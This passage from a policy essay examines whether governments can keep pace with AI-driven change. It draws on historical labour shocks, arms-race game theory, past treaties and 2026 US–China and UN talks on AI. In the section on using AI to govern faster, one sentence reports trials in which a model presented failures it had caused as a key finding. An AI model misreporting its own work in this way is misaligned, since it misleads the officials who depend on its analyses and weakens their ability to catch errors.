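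Negele and colleagues think this gap would be easier to close than Europe's shortage of computing power, because the experts exist and governments mainly have to decide to hire them. Their staffing estimate for Britain comes from an unnamed government source. Staff numbers, like pandemic scores, also measure what a government has rather than how well it decides. Still, an office that cannot recruit people who understand the models will have trouble using even strong legal powers.

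The UN panel is meant to help governments that have no such institute. Its forty experts first met in March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July, days before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They will report every year. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete an assessment, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Yearly reports are a great improvement, but if AI progresses at the rate the AI panel estimates, the tasks AI can handle would become three to eight times as complex between one report and the next.

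The climate panel is slow partly because outside experts and governments review its drafts, which makes the results harder to dismiss. The AI panel can respond faster by issuing short briefs between reports, but these get less scrutiny. The Council on Foreign Relations also questions whether the AI panel can stay independent of the industry, since four of its members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, said in a press release that AI is outpacing "both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

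### Using AI to govern faster

If AI makes events move too fast for governments, they might use AI to keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to build AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and policy advice before the fastest change begins, and to remove the bureaucratic obstacles that keep officials from using the best models. They expect AI advisers more capable than any human to help significantly, but they also expect human brains and fixed institutional schedules to keep limiting how fast governments can make good decisions.

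AI should make some government work much faster. An AI system could summarize 50,000 responses to a public consultation in an afternoon, check a draft law for conflicts with existing ones, or watch hospital records for an unusual disease. It could also help governments produce the wider range of responses that Ashby's law requires, for instance by helping a job centre draw up a different retraining plan for each of 40,000 clerks. Work on the technical standards that held up the AI Act could also go faster, because much of it is drafting and comparing documents.

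The effect on a whole law would be smaller. The AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. Suppose research and drafting took 13 of those months and AI made them ten times as fast. The law would still take more than 27 months, because representatives of 27 countries and several hundred members of parliament would have to bargain over it. If bargaining and voting also took half as long, the total would fall to about 14 months, but that would require politicians to change how they work.

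Some of the remaining delay serves a purpose. A consultation lasts weeks so that people have time to hear of a proposal, work out how it affects them and object. Software may process their objections in an hour, but it does not help them write any sooner. Elections, court appeals and notice periods also give people a chance to stop a mistake. A government that shortened them all would decide faster, but fewer people would be able to correct its mistakes.

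Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows what can happen when officials automate decisions but not the means of correcting them. From 2015 the government used a simple computer calculation, not modern AI, to estimate welfare recipients' earnings and demand repayments. The method was unlawful and produced false or unproven debts against more than 400,000 people. The computer issued demands far faster than people could contest them. Many complained early on, but the government took about four years to abandon the method.

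Xavier argues that public bodies benefit from AI only when they also change their routines and training and make clear who is responsible for each decision, and that they cannot pass that responsibility to a supplier. The paper reviews other research and has no new data, but Robodebt fits its argument well. So do Epoch AI's trials of AI on its own staff's work, in which a model presented failures it had caused as a key finding. A minister who received such an analysis would need someone with the time and knowledge to notice the error, so a government could safely hand over only as much work to AI as it had competent people to check.

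Companies and hostile groups will have the same AI tools as governments, often in newer versions and with fewer rules about using them. A firm can adopt a new model the week it comes out, while a ministry may first need a budget, a security review and a contract. AI could therefore make a government much more capable and still leave it further behind the firms it regulates. To prevent that, officials would need early access to the leading models and permission to use them. Legislatures and finance ministries can arrange this before a crisis but would struggle to do so during one.

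## How well past governments limited the social costs of rapid change

A government that acts too late to prevent harm can still reduce it. The best-known argument for how comes from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who held in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that the damage from an economic change depends on how fast it comes compared with how fast people can adjust. He thought governments often could not choose the direction of a change, but could slow it or help its victims find new livelihoods.

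Suppose machines will eventually replace 100,000 weavers, and those who lose their jobs find new ones at a steady rate as long as any are out of work.

| | Weavers who lose work | New jobs they find each year | Most out of work at once | Total years of unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 20,000 a year for 5 years | 8,000 | 60,000 | 375,000 |
| Slower change | 10,000 a year for 10 years | 8,000 | 20,000 | 125,000 |
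| Faster adjustment | 20,000 a year for 5 years | 16,000 | 20,000 | 62,500 |

Halving the speed of the change removes two-thirds of the unemployment, but it also delays the cheaper cloth. Doubling the speed of adjustment removes five-sixths without that delay, if the government knows how to do it.

Polanyi's main example of governments slowing change was enclosure, in which English landlords fenced off open fields and commons, often to graze sheep. Tudor and early Stuart governments resisted this for about 150 years. Polanyi admitted their laws never stopped enclosure, but argued that they slowed it and so saved England from ruin. That is possible, but he did not estimate how fast enclosure would have gone without them. He also acknowledged that a landlord could sometimes escape a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a field, which suggests the laws may have made little difference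 to the pace.

Polanyi called the wider pattern a "double movement". As governments and merchants extended markets to labour, land and money, other people organized to limit the damage through factory laws, unions and tariffs. He denied that these efforts were merely the work of selfish interest groups. But he didn't think the double movement always ended well, and he traced the collapse of the liberal order in the 1930s and the rise of fascism to the attempt to create a self-regulating market.

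Historians have several objections to Polanyi's account. England had busy markets in land and hired labour centuries before the industrial revolution, so the break was less sharp than he believed. He also accepted much of an 1834 royal commission's report on the Speenhamland system, under which parishes topped up low wages. The commission blamed these payments for low pay and idleness, but later research found that it had used evidence selectively and that parishes mostly paid the supplements because wages were already low. Polanyi's theory also doesn't predict who will organize the protection or how long they will take.

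### Britain's industrial revolution

In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named a period when British workers' output grew much faster than their wages. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the average real wage by only 12 per cent. In Allen's figures, real wages did not grow at all from 1800 to 1830. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent.

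Allen argues that new machines increased the demand for capital, which raised profits from about 20 per cent of national income to over 40 per cent. Owners invested much of these profits, and once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages kept pace with output. If he is right, investment ended the pause in wage growth, and government did little to shorten it.

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) used newer data and found a smaller gap. Output per worker rose by about 38 per cent between 1780 and 1840, and labour's share of national income rose only slightly, from 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860. Capital gained mainly at the expense of landowners.

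The disagreement is partly about how to measure wages. Suppose a mill worker's pay and the price of bread stay the same while the price of cloth falls by 20 per cent. The worker can buy no more bread, but the same pay now costs the employer 25 per cent more cloth. Allen's method measures only what the wage can buy for the worker, whereas labour's share of income depends on what the wage costs the employer in cloth. Crafts concludes that those seeking a historical case of technology sharply reducing labour's share must look elsewhere.

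Crafts estimates that workers' living standards rose by only 12 per cent in the fifty years to 1820. He considers even that a good result, because the population growth of those years would have cut wages by about a quarter in earlier periods. Other historians estimate larger gains, of 35 to 47 per cent between 1780 and 1840.

Averages also hide the people who lost most. The number of cotton handloom weavers in Britain fell from about 240,000 in 1830 to about 43,000 in 1850, and their pay had collapsed well before most of them left the trade. In the 1830s a parliamentary committee backed a plan to regulate their wages, but the House of Commons rejected it.

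Parliament eventually limited working hours. Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill in 1771. An act of 1802 restricted mill apprentices to 12 hours a day, but hardly anyone enforced it. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and created a paid inspectorate, which began with four men for the whole country. Women and teenagers did not get a ten-hour day until an act of 1847. The number of young children in the mills fell after 1833, although the economic historian Clark Nardinelli has argued that better machinery and rising family incomes did more than the law to end child labour in the long run.

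Policy on poverty, by contrast, became less generous. The Poor Law of 1834 aimed to restrict relief for able-bodied people to the workhouse, where conditions were deliberately worse than those of the poorest labourer. Spending on relief fell from about 2 per cent of national income in 1831 to just over 1 per cent in 1841, late in Engels' pause. Allen notes that the old system paid men to stay in the countryside and so reduced migration to the towns. But Parliament cut support without offering people much help to move or retrain.

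The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy in Britain's largest provincial cities fell from 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, and did not exceed its 1820s level until the 1870s. Cholera first struck in 1831. The Public Health Act of 1848 did not require most towns to act, and London did not open its main new sewers until 1865. When cholera returned the next year, most of the Londoners it killed lived in the East End, where the new sewers were not yet working and a water company had supplied contaminated water. In 1875 Parliament finally required every local authority in England and Wales to build the sewers its district needed.

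Sewers are probably the clearest success of the period, but they came more than a century after Arkwright's mill. They were delayed partly because most doctors still blamed cholera on bad air. Limiting factory hours, by contrast, required no new medical knowledge.

### Privatization and early death after communism

In the 1990s, Eastern European governments changed their economies far faster than Britain had. They chose the pace themselves, so their case tests Polanyi's claim about speed more directly. *Deindustrialisation and the post-socialist mortality crisis* (2023) puts excess deaths in the region at around seven million.

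*Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (Stuckler, King and McKee, 2009) compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 from 1989 to 2002. The researchers classed a country as a mass privatizer if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state firms within two years, using vouchers and giveaways to insiders. Mass privatization was associated with a 12.8 per cent rise in these men's death rates, and they suggested job loss as a likely reason. They found no significant link in countries where more than 45 per cent of people belonged to a social organization such as a union, church or sports club.

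Other economists soon challenged the result. *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?* (Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski, 2010) reanalysed the same data and concluded that the claim did not hold. *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis* (Earle and Gehlbach, 2010) recalculated the measure of privatization, allowed a short delay before policy affected deaths, and allowed each country its own underlying trend. According to a summary by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, any two of these changes reduced the correlation to zero or made it negative.

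John Earle, in a column for CEPR, a network of economists, also disputed the claim that privatization raised deaths through job losses. He and two colleagues had followed nearly every manufacturing firm inherited from socialism in Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine, and found no evidence that privatization systematically cut jobs. This is strong evidence against job loss as the link, but deaths could have risen for other reasons. Many Soviet firms had provided housing, clinics and childcare, and often stopped after they were privatized.

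Critics also cite Poland, which had shock therapy without Russia's rise in deaths, according to the World Bank's *Mass privatization and mortality*. But Poland is a weaker counterexample than the Czech Republic, because it freed prices quickly but privatized its large firms slowly. The Czech Republic handed out shares in most of its large firms within a few years, and life expectancy rose.

Alcohol is a rival explanation. *The Gorbachev anti-alcohol campaign and Russia's mortality crisis* attributes a large share of Russia's 40 per cent surge in deaths between 1990 and 1994 to the end of the Soviet campaign against drinking. The two explanations are hard to separate because, as *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* describes, the state gave up control of alcohol almost overnight, just as people were losing jobs, wages and savings.

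The best evidence that speed mattered comes from a later comparison of Russian towns, each dominated by one employer. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) matched ten towns where the main firm passed almost entirely into private hands within two years with ten similar towns where this happened slowly. Interviewers asked residents about the lives and deaths of their relatives. After adjustment for drinking, smoking, education and other differences, working-age men in the fast towns had a 13 per cent higher death rate (margin of error 1 to 26 per cent). The real uncertainty is probably wider, because there were only twenty towns and any other difference between them would have affected everyone living there.

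Privatizing more slowly may therefore have saved lives, but it would not have prevented most of the crisis. Death rates among Russians in their forties and early fifties were 50 to 60 per cent higher in the mid-1990s than in 1980. That rise was much larger than the difference in death rates between towns that privatized quickly and towns that privatized slowly.

Hungary's experience suggests that income support helped too. *Deindustrialization and the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis* (Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues, 2021) found that Hungary lost a larger share of its industrial jobs than Russia, but male life expectancy fell by only 1.5 years, compared with seven in Russia. Hungarians who lost their jobs could draw benefits for up to two years, starting at 70 per cent of previous earnings, and many older workers retired early. In Russia, only 12 per cent of the unemployed received any help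 in 1992, and the average benefit in 1993 was 12 per cent of average pay.

Scheiring and colleagues did not measure the effect of these policies, and they warn against reading their results as causal. In their working paper, they say only that policies "seem to have offset" Hungary's greater job losses, although they drop the "seem" in the abstract of the published version. Hungary also privatized more gradually, and binge drinking was less of a problem there. Its men still did worse than those in Poland, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, where life expectancy rose.

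### The China shock

After 2000, American factories faced a surge of cheap imports from China. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) compared local areas whose industries competed closely with Chinese goods to areas whose industries did not. To separate the effect of China's growth from changes in American demand, they used the rise in Chinese exports to other rich countries. The areas facing closer competition had higher unemployment, lower wages and fewer people in the labour force.

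Economists dispute how many American manufacturing jobs were lost to Chinese competition. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) puts the loss at 1.5 to 2 million between 2000 and 2007, and calls this about a quarter of the total decline. These figures are inconsistent, because American manufacturing lost roughly 3.4 million jobs in those years, and a quarter of that is under 0.9 million. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) estimates that Chinese competition accounted for 55 per cent of the fall between 2000 and 2019 in the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs. A critique published by AEI, an American think tank, argues that correcting problems in Autor, Dorn and Hanson's method tends to cut the estimates by more than half.

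Autor and colleagues found that by 2013, new jobs in shops, clinics, schools and restaurants had made up for the factory jobs lost in the exposed areas. But young people, women and immigrants took most of the new jobs, usually at lower pay. The existing factory workers became less likely to move away, and few changed industry. Most stayed in manufacturing until they retired, and their earnings grew more slowly, while others stopped working. A government that looked only at local employment would have concluded after about a decade that the problem was over.

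Since 1962, the United States' Trade Adjustment Assistance programme had offered retraining and extra benefits to workers who could show that they had lost their jobs because of imports. In areas exposed to import competition, other government payments rose roughly a hundred times as much as the programme's, and even the total increase fell far short of replacing lost income. Much of it went on pensions, disability benefits and medical care, so the government mainly helped people to leave work. Autor and colleagues calculate that average real income fell in many areas, even after allowing for cheaper goods.

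The programme may have helped the people it reached. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared similar applicants whose cases went to lenient or strict officials, and found that those approved earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly advantage had faded by the end. An earlier evaluation for the government was less favourable. In July 2022 Congress let the programme close to new applicants. Its basic flaw was that workers had to prove what had destroyed their jobs, which an ordinary unemployment benefit does not require.

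Gordon Hanson has since proposed larger unemployment payments or tax credits in areas hit by a shock, along with training suited to local employers, according to a summary of the 2021 paper. This would reach more people, but some of the benefit would go to newcomers.

### Denmark and Sweden

Denmark makes it easy to dismiss workers but supports them well afterwards. Members of an unemployment insurance fund can receive up to 90 per cent of their former pay, subject to a cap, for up to two years. In return they must meet advisers, look for work and join training or other programmes.

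In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (2023), Antoine Bertheau and colleagues followed workers who lost their jobs in seven European countries. Danes and Swedes lost the least in earnings, while workers in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost about three times as much, mainly because fewer of them found new work. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of policy, since the countries also differ in schooling, wages and the strength of their economies.

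A Danish trial gives more direct evidence. In 2005 and 2006, officials in two counties used birth dates to choose which newly unemployed people got an early job-search course, frequent meetings and a compulsory programme if they were still out of work after a few months. The economists Brian Krogh Graversen and Jan van Ours found that half of this group left unemployment within 11.5 weeks, compared with 14 weeks for the others. Closer contact with advisers and the wish to avoid the compulsory programme probably explain more of this difference than new skills do.

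Sweden had less success when it tried to expand retraining quickly. Unemployment rose from under 2 per cent in 1990 to over 8 per cent in 1993, and the government put large numbers of people on courses. A review by Lars Calmfors, Anders Forslund and Maria Hemström found that training in the 1990s did not seem to improve participants' job prospects. Courses can do little when there are few vacancies, and good teachers are hard to hire quickly. A phase jump would resemble Sweden's crisis more than Denmark's ordinary turnover.

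### Which remedies worked, and how soon

The fastest remedies were those that governments already had in place when the losses began.

| Remedy | How soon it helped | Evidence that it reduced harm |
|---|---|---|
| British factory inspection | 62 years after Arkwright's mill | Moderate, since child labour was also falling for other reasons |
| London's sewers | 34 years after cholera arrived | Strong |
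| Slower privatization in Russian towns | At once | Moderate, from twenty towns |
| Hungarian benefits and early retirement | As jobs disappeared | Suggestive |
| American trade adjustment aid | Within months for those approved | Mixed, and it reached few people |
| Danish job-search help | Within weeks | Strong, but from a time of low unemployment |

Income support looks more dependable than retraining in a sudden crisis. An office that already pays unemployment benefit can pay five times as many people if it has the money, but a training college can't find five times as many good teachers. Income support also gives people time to look for a new occupation, though neither policy restores the one they lost.

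None of these remedies was global. International institutions mostly encouraged faster change. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank generally favoured rapid privatization in the early 1990s. China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 required the approval of all 142 members, as the Cato Institute notes, but the terms did not oblige anyone to compensate displaced workers. They did allow members to restrict sudden surges of Chinese goods for twelve years, which could have slowed the shock, but successive US presidents mostly chose not to use this power. Outside textiles, which had separate rules, the United States used it only once, on tyres in 2009.

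Rich countries can manage without a global scheme because they can tax the winners at home, but poorer countries may not be able to. If software from California replaces office workers in Manila, the Philippine government has to support those workers but may collect little tax on the profits from the software.

### AI and jobs so far

Current figures do not show an abrupt change in employment. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so even if all of the AI layoffs were in the United States, they would be about 0.3 per cent of the total. The count is also unreliable, since a firm may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or replace staff with AI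 without announcing it.

Goldman Sachs also estimates that employment in construction tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. These jobs may offset the losses in the national total, but few laid-off graphic designers will become electricians.

The decline is clearer in call centres, where the workforce data firm Revelio Labs found employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak (*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, 2026). The fall coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but they may not have caused it. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. So far the decline is slower than in American manufacturing, which lost about a fifth of its jobs between 2000 and 2007.

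A count of layoffs could miss the start of a larger fall in employment. In the areas exposed to Chinese imports, over half of the long-term fall in factory employment came from young people who never entered the industry, so it didn't appear as layoffs. Governments that want early warning of a similar fall in office work should therefore track how many people in their twenties employers are hiring for it.

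## Whether states can bind one another

A government can pay unemployment benefit whatever its neighbours do. It gains much less from restraining a dangerous technology if a rival keeps developing it, because it still faces the danger and also falls behind. An agreement on restraint therefore has to give each state a reason to comply.

### When holding back is the best reply

Suppose two rival states can each race to develop a risky technology or hold back. A state that races alone gains a lead worth $60 billion, and its rival loses $80 billion. Each state's programme also creates a risk of accidents, which costs each state an expected $50 billion. If both race, neither gains a lead, but each bears the risk from both programmes. The table gives the outcomes in billions of dollars, compared with both holding back.

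| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −130, B: +10 |
| A races | A: +10, B: −130 | A: −100, B: −100 |

If B holds back, A is $10 billion better off racing. If B races, A loses $30 billion less by racing too. The same is true of B, so both race, and each ends up $100 billion worse off than if both had held back.

The result depends on how dangerous the technology is. The next table changes only the expected harm from each racing state.

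| Harm from each racer | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +10 | −130 | −100 | Race | Race |
| 70 | −10 | −150 | −140 | Hold back | Race |
| 100 | −40 | −180 | −200 | Hold back | Hold back |

When the harm is $70 billion, each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does, so the difficulty is whether they trust each other. With these figures, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. In general, a state whose rival holds back does best to hold back too when the harm from one more racer exceeds the value of a lead. In Bostrom's "safe first strike", a lead would be worth so much that the harm would hardly ever exceed it.

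Penalties can deter cheating in the most difficult case, where the harm is $50 billion and a cheat gains $10 billion. A fine of just over $20 billion is enough if inspectors catch half of all cheats. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to exceed $100 billion, which would be hard to collect from a great power.

Inspection can also work without a fine. If B discovers A's secret programme early enough to catch up, A loses its lead and ends up with −100 instead of +10. Cheating is then no longer worthwhile if the chance of early discovery exceeds one in eleven. B's threat to start racing is believable, because racing is its best reply to a rival that races. But inspectors who visit a few times a year may catch a five-year bomb programme in time, and probably not a two-month software project.

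Real governments have to guess these figures and may guess differently. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) agreed that AI running out of control would threaten both the United States and China, but disagreed about how likely that was. President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins", which implies that a lead is worth a great deal. Companies reason similarly. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a precautionary slowdown that month, he warned that national security would be in danger if Chinese companies pulled ahead. Shared scientific assessments, such as those of the UN's AI panel, could make agreement easier if they convinced both governments that the harm would be large.

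### What treaties achieve on average

The broadest evidence on treaties comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, PNAS, 2022), which collected 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 strongest. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, the conduct of war, the sea and security mostly did not.

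Hoffman and colleagues also found that, outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that could make a treaty more effective. The treaties that worked seemed to do so by changing what governments regarded as normal, rather than through slower legal processes.

Many of the studies behind these averages compare countries that joined a treaty with countries that did not, so they miss effects that reach both groups. For example, the ban on trading ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty put pressure on those countries too. Governments may also join because they already intended to comply, which makes a treaty look more effective than it was.

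Trade treaties may also succeed partly because violations hurt other countries, which can retaliate. If a country breaks a treaty by taxing imported steel, the exporter loses money and can respond with a tariff of its own. A government that tortures its own citizens does no comparable damage to other governments, so they have less reason to act. Adding a sanctions clause to a human rights treaty would therefore not necessarily make it work like a trade agreement. Few treaties outside trade and finance have strong enforcement, so there is little evidence about how well enforcement would work in other areas.

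### Five attempts

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, governments made their most ambitious attempt to bind one another and came closest to creating the kind of authority that Dror and Bostrom describe. That June, Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity and inspect every country. No great power could veto the punishment of a violator.

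The Baruch Plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over the order of the steps. The United States would destroy its bombs only once the international control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

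Historians disagree about whether either government really wanted the plan. Even if both did, each would have had to accept a period in which the other might keep a decisive advantage. Strict inspections and strong penalties could have deterred cheating once the system was running, but they could not have protected either side while officials were setting it up.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required less. It let five states keep their nuclear weapons, provided they negotiated in good faith on disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today.

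The treaty deserves only part of the credit, because many countries relied on American protection, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons programmes. But the inspectors had something definite to measure. The agency estimates that 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb, and large plants that produce such material are hard to hide completely.

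Inspection also failed in important cases. Until the 1990s inspectors mainly checked the sites that governments declared, and Iraq ran a large secret programme that came to light only after the country's defeat in 1991. The agency then wrote stronger rules, but countries can refuse to adopt them. North Korea expelled its inspectors, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb three years later. Other governments had plenty of warning but no penalty severe enough to stop it.

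The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons for every member, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and it was 1992 before a Russian president admitted the truth.

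Negotiators spent six years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. The objection had some merit, because the tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Most governments seem to have obeyed the ban anyway, perhaps because they saw little military use for germs that could infect their own troops. Restraint was probably their best choice whatever other states did.

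The Montreal Protocol had much better conditions. A few chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and DuPont made about a quarter. Substitutes were within reach. Members banned trade in the chemicals with non-members, and a fund paid poorer countries to switch. American officials had also calculated that their country would gain even if it acted alone, because less ultraviolet light meant fewer skin cancers. Governments have since phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty controls.

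The Montreal Protocol also survived cheating. Around 2013, factories in eastern China began making a banned CFC. Researchers using data from monitoring stations noticed that the gas was disappearing from the air more slowly than it should, and they traced much of the excess to two provinces. Emissions fell back after the Chinese government cracked down. The violation could be detected without inspecting any factories because the gas had drifted across the border.

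The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was meant to limit greenhouse gases, which come from almost every part of an economy and had few cheap substitutes at the time. The United States never ratified it, and China had no limit to meet. A member that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, with 30 per cent added. Canada was on course to miss its target by a wide margin, so in 2011 it announced that it was leaving.

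All 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period met their targets, though some had to buy credits from others. In several of them, the collapse of communist industry had already produced much of the required cut in emissions. World emissions still rose. Countries can therefore comply fully with a treaty that has little effect, because governments agree to what they expected to do anyway and leave when compliance becomes expensive.

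| | Few producers | Visible activity | Cheap substitutes | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes | Mostly | No | Strong, with no veto |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | Mostly | Partly, through allies' protection | Subject to a veto |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Hardly | Yes, other weapons | Subject to a veto |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Trade bans |
| Kyoto Protocol | No | Mostly | No | Easy to escape by leaving |

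Of the five cases, the Montreal Protocol is the only one with all four advantages, and it was the most successful. This is too small a sample to show how much each condition matters, but the failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that harsher penalties make states less willing to accept a draft treaty. Trade bans partly avoid this problem, because members can impose them on non-members without their consent.

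### How AI compares

AI meets the first condition better than most people would expect of software. In *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman notes that a few firms in a few countries control the chips, cloud computing and development of the leading models. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of those firms. But as Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out, publicly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones, and anyone can copy the public models.

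AI training is much harder to monitor. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city and shows up in satellite pictures, but nobody can tell from outside whether its chips are training a dangerous model or recommending videos. Inspectors would have to look at what the machines were doing. Wilkinson and colleagues reported that China has refused to give outsiders access to its models and training methods. American companies also have secrets to protect.

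Advanced AI also has no cheap substitute. Refrigerator makers did not care which gas they used as long as it kept the refrigerator cold, but buyers of advanced AI want the abilities that make it dangerous, such as skill at finding flaws in software.

The United States does have a possible sanction in restricting exports of the best chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department tightened these limits the same week Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The new rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200, which he ranked as Nvidia's second tier, was still the best chip China could buy under licence.

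But a sanction enforces an agreement only if complying brings relief from it. Washington uses the chip limits to stay ahead and has not offered to lift them in return for safety inspections, so the limits give China no reason to admit inspectors. The threat also weakens as China makes more of its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese firms had ordered few H200s while China built up its own supply, although he thought the country was probably many years behind.

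AI resembles nuclear weapons because few organizations can build the most advanced systems. It resembles biological weapons because peaceful use is hard to tell from hostile use. An agreement to limit the largest training runs might work roughly as well as nuclear inspection if governments let inspectors in. An agreement not to misuse models already in circulation would have most of the weaknesses of the Biological Weapons Convention.

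### What governments have agreed about AI

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The General Assembly had set it up a year earlier as a place for governments, companies and researchers to compare experience and discuss cooperation. It covers only non-military AI and ends with a non-binding summary by its chairs. The next one is due in New York in 2027, and its conclusions can inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding statement on technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

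American and Chinese officials held formal bilateral talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and first discussed it in their trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited the White House later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost the same. The American one uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence", and promises another exchange "by" November, while the Chinese one promises it "in" November.

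These are political promises, and neither government has any legal duty to use the channel. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for a warning, or what the warning would have to include. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, raised similar concerns in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"). It proposed that the two sides define what counts as a major risk, set a deadline for reporting an incident and decide what would happen to a government that failed to report one. It also warned that the mechanism could not remain a verbal agreement.

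Bessent had slightly different hopes for November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The article also notes that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Exchanging testing methods would do little to reduce either side's lead. It could also build the trust two states need when each would show restraint if it expected the other to do so.

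Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but he gave two versions of the agreement. In one, humans should take part in "any military decisions" by AI, and in the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose by itself to destroy a single truck would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

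The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"; Yang and Wang, 2026), does not mention a military agreement. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that in late November neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. The understanding is weaker than the November 2024 announcement by Xi's and President Biden's governments that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which was also not legally binding.

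It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) had described a new dialogue in Shenzhen, and the two presidents talked about AI there, but neither Yang and Wang's account nor Bessent's interview describes a separate session between AI officials. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next") still described the next round as scheduled for that month. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who wrote it, argued that warnings help only after something has gone wrong, so the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

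Governments have gone further on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They have discussed these weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start drafting rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write a text. Governments have not yet decided whether it will be legally binding, so for now none of them has to give up any weapon.

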